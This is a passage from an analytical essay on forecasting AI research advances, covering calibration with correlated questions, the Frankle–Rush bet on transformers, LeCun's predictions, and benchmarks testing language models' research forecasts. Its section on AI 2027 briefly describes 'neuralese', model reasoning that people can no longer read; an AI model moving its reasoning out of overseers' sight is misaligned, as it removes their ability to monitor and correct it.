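so the forecaster says 20% ten times. Suppose this is exactly right, and that the method does arrive. AI will probably pass about nine of the ten tests, and the forecaster will look foolish. If the tests were independent, the chance of passing at least seven would be less than 0.1%, and a critic would have good reason to call the forecaster badly calibrated. But the true chance is about 20%, because all the tests depend on the same discovery.

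We can calculate how many independent questions the ten are worth. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ questions provide as much information about the average as

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Here $\rho$ is about 0.77, which makes the ten questions worth about 1.3.

The outcome is just as misleading when the method doesn't arrive. AI then probably passes none of the tests, and the forecaster looks slightly too optimistic. Someone who ignored new methods and said 2.5% would have the better score four times out of five.

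Real exercises have the same problem. ChatGPT alone did five of the tasks in the 2022 survey. The four AI outcomes in the persuasion tournament all came from better language models, so the experts' lead over superforecasters there might rest on one or two events. Reasoning models sped up progress on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*. Epoch AI also suggests that the five tests in the 2025 survey may all reflect one underlying ability.

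If events that a group calls 10% likely happen 30% of the time, we need around 20 independent questions to have a good chance of noticing the error. The exercises described here include well over a hundred questions, but probably only a handful of independent surprises: the techniques behind Minerva, the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4, reasoning models, and the mathematics of 2026. All of these made AI better sooner than most forecasters expected. That is some evidence that people leave too little room for new methods, but we picked these events because they were surprising. The 2016 survey and the accurate forecasts for 2025 should count too.

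### Possible remedies

The size of forecasters' errors seems to depend on whether a new method arrives, which a fixed correction for past bias can't account for. In Hypermind's first miss, forecasters predicted a gain of about 6 points on MATH, and the real gain was 43, about seven times as much. Multiplying the predicted gains for 2025 by seven would have put all five scores above the maximum possible. A correction based on the 2016 survey would not have changed the 2022 survey's dates, since Levermore found that moving the 2016 dates in either direction made them worse.

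A milder version is to treat a past miss as a warning. At least one participant in the persuasion tournament cited Hypermind's failure on MATH as a reason not to underestimate progress. Steinhardt did something similar in his own forecasts and did better than the professionals who had missed the first time.

Widening the intervals is a better general remedy. For the 2024 record on MATH, Steinhardt and the tournament's AI experts had almost the same median, about 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. A 95th percentile should leave a 5% chance of a higher result. In August 2023 Metaculus put that chance at 7% for Steinhardt's forecast, 15% for the experts' and 25% for the superforecasters'.

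Forecasters can widen their intervals in a more deliberate way by reserving some probability for methods they can't name. Suppose someone thinks that AI has a 1% chance of passing a test with known methods. They then set aside 10% for an unknown method that would give it a 50% chance. Their new forecast is

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 5.9\%$$

The change lowers the penalty from 4.61 to 2.83 if AI passes and raises it by only 0.05 if it doesn't. It therefore improves the average score as long as AI passes more than about 3% of such tests. However, a forecaster who reserves too much probability for unknown methods on every question will make uninformative forecasts.

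Organisers can also ask conditional questions. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study with 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Such questions separate disagreements about whether an advance will happen from disagreements about its effects. Two people who both give a milestone a 20% chance may have very different reasons, and a new method may give only one of them cause to revise that estimate.

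Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition is never met. If each of ten possible advances has a 20% chance of arriving, organisers can expect to score only about two of the ten conditional forecasts. They could also ask forecasters for the chance that each advance arrives, which they can score whether or not it does.

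## Betting on a named discovery

Some forecasters bet on a specific discovery instead of reserving probability for methods they can't name. They predict that a particular design will replace the transformer, or that companies will adopt a particular training method by a particular year. Such a forecast is easier to picture than "something new will turn up", and people tend to overestimate its probability.

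### Several claims in one

Suppose someone predicts in 2026 that state-space models will replace the transformer in the best language models by 2030. Somebody has to build a version that beats transformers in small experiments, it has to keep its lead at large scale, the leading companies have to switch to it, and all this has to happen before the deadline. If the forecaster gives the first step 70% and each of the other three 50%, assuming each time that the earlier steps have happened, the whole forecast has a probability of

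$$0.7\times 0.5\times 0.5\times 0.5\approx 9\%$$

although no single step looks unlikely.

The steps can also contain further steps. Saying that a design "scales", for example, involves several separate claims. Soon after Mamba appeared, Interconnects' *State-space LLMs* (2023) listed some that nobody had yet shown to be true of state-space models. The models had to keep graphics chips busy in large training runs, stay good after fine-tuning, learn from examples in their input, and fit enough information into a summary of fixed size.

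Multiplying can also make a forecast too low if the forecaster guesses the four probabilities separately and ignores how they are related. A design that does unusually well in small experiments is more likely to scale, and companies are more likely to adopt one that scales. Splitting a forecast into enough steps can also make almost any outcome look unlikely, since ten steps at 80% each come to 11%.

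Most people judge a detailed forecast to be more likely than a general one, because detail makes a story more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would break off relations. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, even though its scenario included the same break in relations. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason they could imagine for the break. Naming a method can likewise make a predicted breakthrough seem more likely.

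### Leaving room for something else

A forecaster can name several candidates and reserve some probability for a catch-all covering any outcome not on the list, but people tend to reserve too little. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported an experiment with a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, ending in "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram gave that category about 8%. When the researchers removed several of the listed causes, the figure should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to about 14%.

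To see what this costs, suppose Dana and Eli each name the same four possible successors to the transformer. Dana gives each one 15% and keeps 40% for something else. Eli gives each one 24.5% and keeps 2%. If a named design wins, Dana's log-score penalty is 1.90 and Eli's is 1.41. If an unlisted design wins, Dana's is 0.92 and Eli's is 3.91. Let $u$ be the true chance of an unlisted winner. Eli expects the better score only if

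$$(1-u)(1.90-1.41) > u\,(3.91-0.92)$$

which means that $u$ has to be below about 14%.

| True chance of an unlisted winner | Dana's average penalty | Eli's average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.85 | 1.53 |
| 14% | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 40% | 1.50 | 2.41 |

The record of deep learning suggests that $u$ is well above 14%. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's 2015 review described recurrent networks with attention, neural Turing machines and memory networks. A list made from it would have missed the transformer, unless the judge accepted recurrent networks with attention as a match. Even if the transformer's successor has already been published, a list of four candidates leaves nearly all the redesigned attention mechanisms in Gwern's bibliography in the catch-all.

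Dana's cautious forecast, a 15% chance for each of four designs, is little help to a company deciding which one to build chips for. Someone with unpublished results from one of the four should give that design a higher probability.

### The Frankle and Rush wager

A bet on whether an existing design will keep its lead doesn't require a list of possible successors. In 2022 Jonathan Frankle, a computer scientist then at Harvard, and Sasha Rush, who worked at Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, made a public bet of this kind. Frankle bet that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" would still hold "the state-of-the-art position" on "most benchmarked tasks" involving language, and Rush bet that it would not. The quoted wording comes from Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money betting market on the same proposition.

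Rush named no sum when he described the bet on a podcast, and MLSys' abstract for his 2023 talk, *Do we need Attention?*, calls it "an off-hand wager". But both men put their names to the bet, so each has some reputation at stake, whatever else they agreed to.

In the podcast, recorded in October 2022, Rush gave two reasons for taking his side (Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*). The first was that S4, an early state-space model, had done well on several tasks. The second came from preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years. He concluded that nothing important about the core design had changed, and he wondered whether that could last another five years. He also wanted to believe that a researcher with a small budget could still come up with something radically new.

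He already expected to lose. Training a very large model takes years of planning, so he thought companies would avoid major changes even if a better design existed. He also expected chipmakers to build hardware to suit the transformer, which would make alternatives even harder to try. He said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing. Of the steps above, he was fairly hopeful about the idea and pessimistic about adoption.

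Frankle gave his reasons in a podcast that TubeGraph summarises. Researchers proposed many small changes to the transformer in its early years, but the models that companies train are still close to the original. Good designs are very hard to find, and it took about a generation to get from the LSTM to the transformer. He thinks science moves in big leaps followed by periods of consolidation, and he calls it "ahistorical" to expect something to suddenly replace the transformer. His base rate includes only one earlier case, the move from the LSTM to the transformer, though the many failed modifications add some support.

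Gott's formula gives a baseline for the bet. The transformer paper came out in June 2017, about 9.55 years before the deadline of 1 January 2027. Under the formula, the chance of no equally large advance before the deadline is the share of those years that has already passed, which was 56% in October 2022. This underestimates Frankle's chances, because Rush also needed the new design to take the lead on most benchmarks by the deadline.

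In May 2024, two Metaculus users, will_aldred and elifland, posted a version of the bet for forecasters on that site. The table shows how the probability of Frankle winning changed on the two sites.

| Date | Manifold | Metaculus | Gott's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | | 72% | 77% |
| August 2025 | 56% | 92% | 86% |
| November 2025 | | 98% | 88% |
| April 2026 | 64% | | 93% |

In August 2025 Metaculus and Manifold were 36 percentage points apart. Metaculus had only about 16 forecasters on the question that year, and Manifold's traders were risking play money, so neither number deserves much weight. Manifold's wording may also have kept its price down. If a clearly different design had a 5% chance of leading by the deadline, a price of 56% would imply a 41% chance that the judges would otherwise refuse to call the leading model transformer-like. That seems too high, but traders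 were asking about hybrids and mixtures of experts, and the answers weren't on the linked page.

One trader gave up a bet on Rush's side for a different reason. The trader expected researchers to mostly stop looking for new designs and work on reinforcement learning instead, which the success of reasoning models makes plausible. A breakthrough in training can leave the transformer in place and even strengthen its position, because companies can then improve their models without risking a new design.

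As of 5 December 2026, with less than four weeks left, Frankle is very likely to win. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed competing designs in October 2025 and still described transformers as dominant. Since then, no developer has shown that a design without attention leads on most language tests. The companies with the strongest models don't publish their full designs, so outsiders can't check every layer. The proposition has no rule for judging undisclosed designs and doesn't list the benchmarks.

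### What counts as transformer-like

The proposition also doesn't define "transformer-like". This matters more now than it did in 2022, because many newer designs mix attention with other mechanisms, and some can accurately be called either a transformer or a recurrent network.

A little algebra shows why. For each word, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To produce its output at position $t$, it compares $q_t$ with the key of every earlier word, turns the results into weights with an exponential function (the softmax), and adds up the values using those weights. Dan Fu of Together AI explains in a talk published by Latent Space (2024) what happens without the softmax. The output becomes

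$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t}(q_t\cdot k_s)\,v_s=\Big(\sum_{s\le t}v_s k_s^{\top}\Big)q_t=S_t\,q_t$$

where

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The sum on the left compares $q_t$ with every key, as attention does. The version on the right updates a fixed-size table $S$ once per word without revisiting earlier words, as a recurrent network does. Both give the same output. Researchers call this linear attention because the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

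The developers of RWKV, a model of this family, say it can be written as either a transformer or a recurrent network. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* similarly describes Mamba-2 as both a state-space model and a form of linear attention. If linear attention counts as transformer-like, Rush could lose his bet even if the winning model is a close relative of the one that inspired it. He knew the categories were hard to separate, and he made a word game out of them that Interconnects reprinted in 2023.

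Hybrid models raise a different problem, because it is unclear whether they count as transformers. Models that keep only a fixed-size summary of what they have read are poor at retrieving a particular detail from much earlier in the text. On a test of this skill, researchers at Stanford found that a 70-million-parameter model with attention beat a 1.4-billion-parameter model without it. Developers therefore often keep a few attention layers and replace the others. Jamba, released in 2024, alternates blocks of transformer and Mamba layers, and one of the first questions traders asked on Manifold was whether it would count. Another trader reported that Rush, when asked about mixture-of-experts models, said that if the experts are transformers, so is the model.

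In 2022 Potts asked Rush about diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. Rush wasn't sure whether one built mostly from self-attention would count for the bet, and said he would have to talk to Frankle.

Two Manifold markets use stricter versions of the question. *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* requires a successor to differ from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks, and it resolves in the transformer's favour if the result is too close to call. On that reading, a hybrid still counts as a transformer. The price was 97% in December 2025. In *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs we currently use*, the researcher Nicholas Carlini asks whether the best system will be recognisable as an improved Llama, Meta's openly released transformer. He counts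 state-space and diffusion models as new. His market had very little trading, with prices of 80% for January 2027 and 52% for January 2030. His wording doesn't settle how to classify a hybrid that is only one quarter Llama-style transformer.

### LeCun's three to five years

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, made a bolder prediction at Davos in January 2025. He said it in several ways, which the transcript of the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* records:

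- A new paradigm for the design of AI systems would emerge within three to five years.
- Large language models had a shelf life of probably three to five years, and within five "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore", at least as the central component of an AI system.
- Language models were "not going to be with us five years from now".

These are different forecasts. A new paradigm could emerge by January 2030 while most people still use language models, making the first right and the third wrong. The second version is probably the fairest to score, because LeCun added the phrase about a central component immediately after the remark about people's right minds. It also fits his comparison of a language model to Broca's area, a small part of the brain that handles language while other parts do the thinking. By that analogy, a future system might still contain a language model.

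His main reason was that text holds too little information about the physical world. A large language model trains on roughly $10^{14}$ bytes, which is nearly all public text. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, which also comes to about $10^{14}$ bytes. Sight does supply a lot of data, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that data a system needs to reason or plan, or that learning from it would require a new paradigm.

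LeCun was partly describing his own plan. He said his group at Meta would have systems of a completely different kind within three to five years if its work succeeded on schedule. He left in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, and two months later at Davos he complained that the industry was "completely LLM-pilled", as Fortune (2026) reported. If he was right, the industry had made little progress toward the adoption he had forecast in the forecast's first year.

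The new company does make his ideas more likely to get a proper test. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that the company, then less than three months old, raised $1.03 billion in March at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Investors can pay that much without thinking success is likely. If success would make the company worth $350 billion, a 1% chance of it would justify the valuation.

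His later statements are more cautious. In April 2026 he told Brown University (2026) that within five years people might at best be convinced they were "on a good path" to human-level intelligence. At the VivaTech conference, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he called language models useful and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but insisted that they offer no path to human-level intelligence. Even if he is right about that, his prediction for 2030 could be wrong, because people have no reason to give up a tool that translates and writes code better than they can. Gott's formula gives a 16% chance of an advance as big as deep learning within three years. LeCun's second version should be less likely still, because it also requires such an advance to displace language models from the centre of new systems in the same three years.

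### The advances named in AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published AI 2027, a month-by-month story about a fictional AI company. In the story, the company makes two algorithmic advances in March 2027 with the help of thousands of automated researchers.

One of the two advances is neuralese. A reasoning model normally carries its reasoning forward as text. Choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys only about 17 bits, since $\log_2 100{,}000\approx 16.6$. With neuralese, the model would feed its internal vectors, each made of thousands of numbers, back into its own early layers. These vectors could carry far more information than text, but people couldn't read them. The other advance is iterated distillation and amplification. Developers use a lot of computation to run a model on hard problems, train a new model to reach the same answers with less computation,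 and then repeat the process with the new model.

Neither idea was new. Researchers at Meta had published a small-scale version of neuralese in 2024, and AlphaGo's successor had improved through a loop much like iterated distillation and amplification. "AI 2027" was therefore betting on when known methods would be adopted at scale, not on an invention. The obstacle to neuralese is that feeding each step's vectors into the next gives up the transformer's parallel training, which makes training less efficient. "AI 2027" guessed that the benefits would outweigh this loss by 2027.

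AI 2027 also said that if neuralese didn't arrive, something with a similar effect might, such as models that think in an artificial language people can't follow. Including this alternative is sensible because the scenario depends on people losing the ability to read a model's thoughts, however that happens. But it makes the forecast harder to prove wrong, and a reader who checks only for neuralese will be testing a narrower claim than the one AI 2027 made.

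In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. The two named advances weren't due until March 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace from April 2025, they would arrive in about March 2028. That adjustment makes more sense for a trend than for a single idea, which a company might adopt early or never.

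The four forecasts would need quite different evidence to settle them.

| Forecast | Deadline | Evidence needed | Where judges could disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-like models still lead | 1 January 2027 | The designs of the models with the best language scores | Hybrids, linear attention and secret designs |
| Language models no longer central | January 2030 | What companies build new AI systems around | What makes a component central |
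| Neuralese | March 2027 | A company's account of how its best model reasons | Whether a substitute with the same effect counts |
| Distillation and amplification | March 2027 | A company's account of its training | How much of the loop has to be new |

The last of these forecasts is the easiest to score generously. DeepSeek had already trained its R1 model partly on the best answers of an earlier version, and then trained smaller models on R1's answers. A lenient judge could have marked the forecast correct on the day it came out, much as an optimist could have done with Simon's prediction about computer music in 1957.

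### Writing criteria for an unknown method

Forecasters betting on a new method have to write resolution criteria for something they have never seen. One way is to define the method by its effect. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* discusses Sam Altman's bet that somebody will find a new architecture, which Altman defined by the size of its gain. People can score such a forecast without recognising the idea, as long as they agree on how to measure the gain.

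The same approach works for other vague events. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus bet $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. They defined a crash as meeting at least two of three listed criteria. During 2026, Marcus judged that the companies had earned too much for that to happen and asked for his money. They could still disagree about whether the criteria captured what people mean by a crash, but they had settled that question for the bet when they made it.

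However, something other than the named discovery could produce the same effect. A company could reach a given test score with better data or a larger budget, so a criterion meant to detect a new design has to hold both fixed. Otherwise, GPT-3 would count as a new method, even though it was mostly a larger version of GPT-2.

Another solution is to define the method by what it is not, as Carlini does when he asks for something unlike Llama. Such a definition needs a rule for partial cases. Kimi Linear, the hybrid with full attention in a quarter of its layers, counts as new under a rule that allows full attention in fewer than half the layers, but as old under a rule that allows none.

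A rule about running time can be clearer than one about names. Dubach cites a proof that computing attention requires quadratic time unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Any design that runs faster than that therefore almost certainly computes something other than attention. Kimi Linear still takes quadratic time, because its full-attention layers compare every pair of positions.

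Exclusion has its own weakness, since a design can be completely different and no better. It therefore makes sense to combine the two approaches. For example, a question could ask whether, by the end of 2029, anyone will have published a language model that meets three conditions:

1. No layer compares every pair of positions in the text.
2. It matches the loss of a good transformer that was trained on the same data with at least five times as much compute.
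3. Its training used at least a hundredth of the compute of the largest language model with a published figure.

If nobody has published the named discovery by the deadline, the answer is no, even if people suspect that a company has made it in secret.

It helps to test a draft like this on past cases. With "no recurrence" as the first condition and a recurrent network as the comparison, the transformer would have passed in 2017, because its smaller version beat Google's recurrent system with about a seventh of the compute. Bahdanau's 2014 network would have failed because it kept its recurrence. If either result had been wrong, the writer could have changed the draft before anyone bet on it.

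A question's criteria can also reintroduce a hidden combination of conditions. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* considers benchmark results, use in products and adoption by major laboratories, across language, vision and other areas. Its price of 15% covers all of these together, so it can't show whether traders doubted that a better design would appear or only that companies would switch so soon. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* has a narrower test. It lists the parts that the best model must contain, but the question's author alone decides which model is best.

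Asking separately about the published result, its use by a leading company and its market share would show where people disagree. Rush and Frankle might have given similar answers about the published result in 2022, since Rush's main worry was that companies wouldn't take the risk.

A forecaster can also ask about the effect alone by keeping only the second and third conditions. Someone who gives 50% to that question and 10% to the full version thinks the improvement, if it comes, will probably come from a design that keeps some attention. If they are right, the next large improvement could arrive and every bet on the transformer's survival would still win.

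## Whether language models can forecast research advances

People who forecast AI often wait years to learn whether they were right. Researchers can test a language model's forecasts much sooner, because its training data stop at a known date, the training cutoff. They ask the model about advances published after that date and compare its answers with what happened.

Testing a model on past advances works only if the model has no other way to learn the outcome. A model with web access might find the paper it is supposed to predict, and a question can give away its answer by using a name that the discoverers invented. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed new method names and acronyms from their questions. They also dated each advance by its earliest public version, since a preprint can appear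 months before the journal article. In *ForeSci*, Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) turned off web search and gave each model a fixed library of older papers. They then searched 5,000 answers for names that became public only after the cutoff, found 117 possible cases, and judged that none was a leak. Some hindsight remains, because the people who write the questions know which advances happened.

### CUSP's four kinds of question

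Wu and colleagues posted the CUSP benchmark in May 2026 and later revised it. It covers 4,760 advances, including 1,141 in AI, from eight scientific disciplines between January 2024 and March 2026. Models answer 17,429 questions about whether an advance will be achieved by a given date, which of four methods will achieve it, when it will become public, and how they would try to achieve it.

DeepSeek R1, which has a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, answered questions about GLM-4.5, a language model from August 2025. It gave a 70% chance that a model of limited size would reach GLM-4.5's test scores by that month. It also correctly picked a mixture-of-experts design from four options. But it predicted that the advance would come in July 2026, 11 months too late.

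The table shows how the six models did on advances published after their cutoffs.

| Model | Training cutoff | Chose the right method (guessing: 25%) | Judged whether it would be achieved (guessing: 50%) | Median date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 79% | 49% | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 70% | 53% | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 59% | 48% | 10 months late |
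| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 53% | 52% | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 47% | 53% | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 43% | 45% | 4 months late |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also well calibrated when choosing a method. All six were overconfident about whether advances would be achieved.

The near-chance scores in the fourth column are weaker evidence against forecasting ability than they appear. To get questions with the answer "no", Wu and colleagues altered true claims, for instance by raising a threshold, until the source's abstract no longer supported them. Someone else might still have achieved the altered result, which would make "no" the wrong answer. Unrestricted web search also barely helped GPT-5.4, which scored 53% without it and 55% with it on 123 advances after its cutoff. The questions aren't meaningless, since GPT-4o reached 78% with unrestricted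 search on a larger sample, but GPT-5.4's score may reflect trouble with the altered claims more than a lack of foresight. Some models hardly distinguished the two versions. Llama 3.3, for example, answered "yes" to 93% of the true claims and 91% of the altered ones.

Part of the lateness comes from how the advances were selected. Suppose ten equally difficult advances will arrive one per year, and a forecaster knows this but not their order. A sensible single prediction for each is about five years away. If a test includes only the advance that arrived in the first year, the forecaster will look more than four years late. CUSP similarly includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Llama 3.3's small error isn't a sign of skill, because many of its predicted dates fall around mid-2025 regardless of the question.

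Wu and colleagues also asked models to forecast some results that were not yet known. In April 2026, when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, they asked when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than every model had predicted. This fits the pattern of late predictions, but early results are biased towards that pattern because questions that resolve quickly can be reported first.

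In the separate results for AI, only GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were forecasting every advance, because their training ended before the first advance in the set. The other models' results mix advances from before and after their training cutoffs. GPT-4o chose the right method 46% of the time and was right 54% of the time about whether an advance would be achieved. Llama 3.3 scored 33% and 38%, respectively. GPT-4o predicted the dates of AI advances much better than those of other advances. Its date score was 0.42 for AI and 0.18 overall, where 1 means the exact month and about 0.5 means an error of seven months.

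Within AI, the six models averaged 64% when predicting whether claims about benchmarks would come true and 39% for claims about neural network architectures. Human forecasters also found it easier to extend a trend than to foresee a design. However, the architecture group contains only about ten advances.

People answered questions about 100 AI advances more accurately than GPT-4o when both had the same background material. They were right 73% of the time about whether an advance would be achieved, against 52.5% for GPT-4o, and chose the right method 67% of the time, against 40%. However, the people answered after many of the advances had happened. They skipped any they recognised, but they still knew roughly how the field had developed. GPT-4o was also one of the weaker models tested.

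### Recognising an idea and proposing one

The models did much worse when they had to propose a method themselves. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, scores for technical detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2 out of 10, but scores for alignment, which is roughly how well a proposal matched the approach that worked, rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. Another language model graded the proposals, and its scores agreed only modestly with those of human graders (a correlation of 0.34 on 60 answers).

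A simple model shows why choosing from a list is so much easier. Suppose a forecaster considers the right idea $w$ times as likely as each wrong one, and picks among $N$ ideas in proportion to those weights. The chance of picking the right one is

$$\frac{w}{w+N-1}$$

GPT-5.4's 79% accuracy on four-option questions implies a $w$ of about 11, compared with about 3.3 for a judge who picks the better of two ideas 77% of the time.

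| Ideas to choose from | $w$ = 11.4 | $w$ = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 77% |
| 4 | 79% | 52% |
| 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.3% |

The same judgement that looks impressive with four options would rarely find the right idea among a thousand. The calculation also assumes that the right idea is on the list, but no one can list a new concept, like the wheel in MacIntyre's example, without having already thought of it.

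Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, tested how well models forecast research without a list of options to choose from. For 52 machine learning topics and 12 monthly cutoffs, they gave a model papers from before the cutoff and had it write five ideas. A second model checked whether any of the ideas matched papers from the next few months. Working from a summary of recent papers, GPT-4.1 had at least one match 76% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had at least one match 95% of the time.

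The small model, Qwen2.5, produced vaguer ideas, which averaged 6.6 on a 12-point scale of generality, compared with 3.6 for GPT-4.1's. Across the forecasts that Li and colleagues rated, the most specific group matched later papers 21% of the time and the broadest group 41%. A broad idea has many chances to succeed because there were an average of 313 later papers to match. Li and colleagues couldn't determine how much of Qwen2.5's lead came from vagueness, and they don't claim that either model precisely anticipated new work.

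Deciding whether a paper matches a forecast is also hard. One forecast described an automated search for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) using planned tactics. The judge accepted a paper in which the attacking program chose among seven listed attacks, but rejected one in which it discovered its own strategies. In an earlier study, human annotators agreed on such matches only slightly more often than they would by chance.

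### Judging which ideas will succeed

Most of the ideas behind recent breakthroughs were published before anyone knew how well they would work, so a forecaster who could rank existing ideas would be useful. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues gave language models descriptions of two methods from the same paper and asked which had done better on a set of tests. GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 older pairs and able to look up earlier papers, chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

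Before this training, GPT-4.1 scored 52%, which Wen and colleagues describe, a little harshly, as no better than guessing. They asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model that guessed at random each time would have scored only 25%. Training helped a lot, which suggests that tests of models without such training may understate what those models could learn to do.

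On 45 harder pairs of research ideas about language models, the majority view of five researchers was right 22 times (48.9%), about what chance would give, and the trained system was right 29 times (64.4%). Using the best researcher for each topic, chosen after the results were known, gave 60%. The sample is small, and random guessing would get at least 29 right about 4% of the time. The system was also right on 21 of 33 unpublished ideas, whose results it could not have seen in training, but this is weaker evidence of skill. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has since assembled a larger set of 11,488 pairs from 724 public leaderboards to train much smaller models on the same task.

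A method can do well in an experiment without becoming important. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used citations and conference awards as signs of importance. Models were given a new paper's title, abstract and authors, and had to choose which of four award levels it had reached. The eleven models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 33.6%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Letting models analyse files of older papers raised their accuracy on citations by about 10 percentage points but barely helped with awards. A method's importance can take years to become clear, as with the transformer, which was introduced five years before ChatGPT. Ye and colleagues counted citations within a year of publication, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict early attention.

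ForeSci tested models on tasks such as choosing promising research directions, identifying bottlenecks and ranking research plans. Running GPT-5.2 as an agent raised its agreement with later developments from 0.62 to at most 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the persuasiveness of its answers from 0.69 to as much as 0.75. A persuasive answer with good references could still be badly wrong. For example, one agent ranked the evaluation of embodied AI (systems that act in a physical or simulated world) last because the tools were immature. The reference answer, which drew on later papers, ranked it first because the lack of mature tools was the main bottleneck. Tian and colleagues reduced such errors by adding checks between gathering evidence and deciding, but average agreement rose by only 0.03.

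### A simulated year of AI research

Before researchers used language models to forecast advances, they often treated forecasting as link prediction. They built a network that linked scientific concepts if they had appeared in the same paper, and a program predicted which unconnected concepts would be linked next. A 2023 paper by Mario Krenn and others did this for AI, and a later network drew on 21 million papers. Link prediction can suggest that researchers will combine two topics, but not what they will find. It also can't predict a concept that isn't in the network yet.

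*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict the contents of future papers, using a collection of 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025. In one task, a model received the main earlier works that a future paper would build on and had to write that paper's title and abstract. GPT-5 scored 5.6 on a 10-point scale of similarity to the real abstract, compared with 4.3 for one of those earlier works picked at random.

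Knowing which earlier works a paper will build on is a big hint about what it will contribute. In another task, models had to predict those works from the paper's authors alone. About 7% of the papers a GPT-5 agent ranked highest were correct. Together, the two results suggest that current models can often guess roughly what researchers will produce from a known set of earlier works, but can seldom predict which works they will choose.

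Ajith and colleagues then simulated a year of research, starting from October 2024. For each simulated day, their program set the number of papers, assembled teams of authors, and selected earlier papers for the teams to build on. GPT-5 wrote the titles and abstracts, which became part of the literature available to later papers.

The simulated papers were less varied than real ones from the same period, and they became less novel as the year went on. This decline in novelty largely disappeared when Ajith and colleagues compared the papers only with the literature from before the simulation, so the papers were becoming more like one another, not more like older work. The lack of variety seems to come mainly from GPT-5's writing, since the simulated teams and reading lists were more varied than real ones.

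The simulation also left out experiments. GPT-5 only described plausible papers, whereas real researchers change direction when a method fails or works surprisingly well. A simulation that ran even small experiments might produce more variety, though it would cost far more.

### Stronger models and discovery without forecasting

The strongest model tested in CUSP is GPT-5.4, and the leading systems of late 2026 are considerably more capable. They are probably better at choosing from a list, since accuracy on CUSP's method questions rose from 53% for GPT-4o to 79% for GPT-5.4. It is less clear whether they are much better at proposing the right idea, since alignment rose by only about one point between the same two models. In PreScience, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-5 at writing the abstracts of future papers, even though GPT-5.2's training data overlapped with the test period.

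Newer models are also harder to test this way. If a model's training data runs to the summer of 2026, it could include every advance in CUSP's original set, so researchers need new questions for each generation of models. If a company releases a model soon after its training cutoff, there will be few later advances to test it on.

AI systems may not need to forecast discoveries in order to make them. In September 2026, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that its AI agents had found, but that doesn't tell us whether they could have predicted the solution a year earlier. A system can instead try many approaches and check the results. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, 300 attempts give a

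$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%$$

chance of at least one success. A system that discovered something better than the field did could even look like a poor forecaster, because CUSP and PreScience give credit for resembling what people published.

Forecasting matters more when ideas take more time or money to test. Experts spent an average of 103 hours trying out each unpublished idea in Wen and colleagues' test. At that rate, 300 attempts would take about 31,000 hours, or roughly 15 years of full-time work for one person. A judge that raised the success rate from 1% to 3% would cut the number of attempts needed to about 100. The savings could be greatest for methods like the transformer that gain their advantage at large scale, where experiments cost the most.
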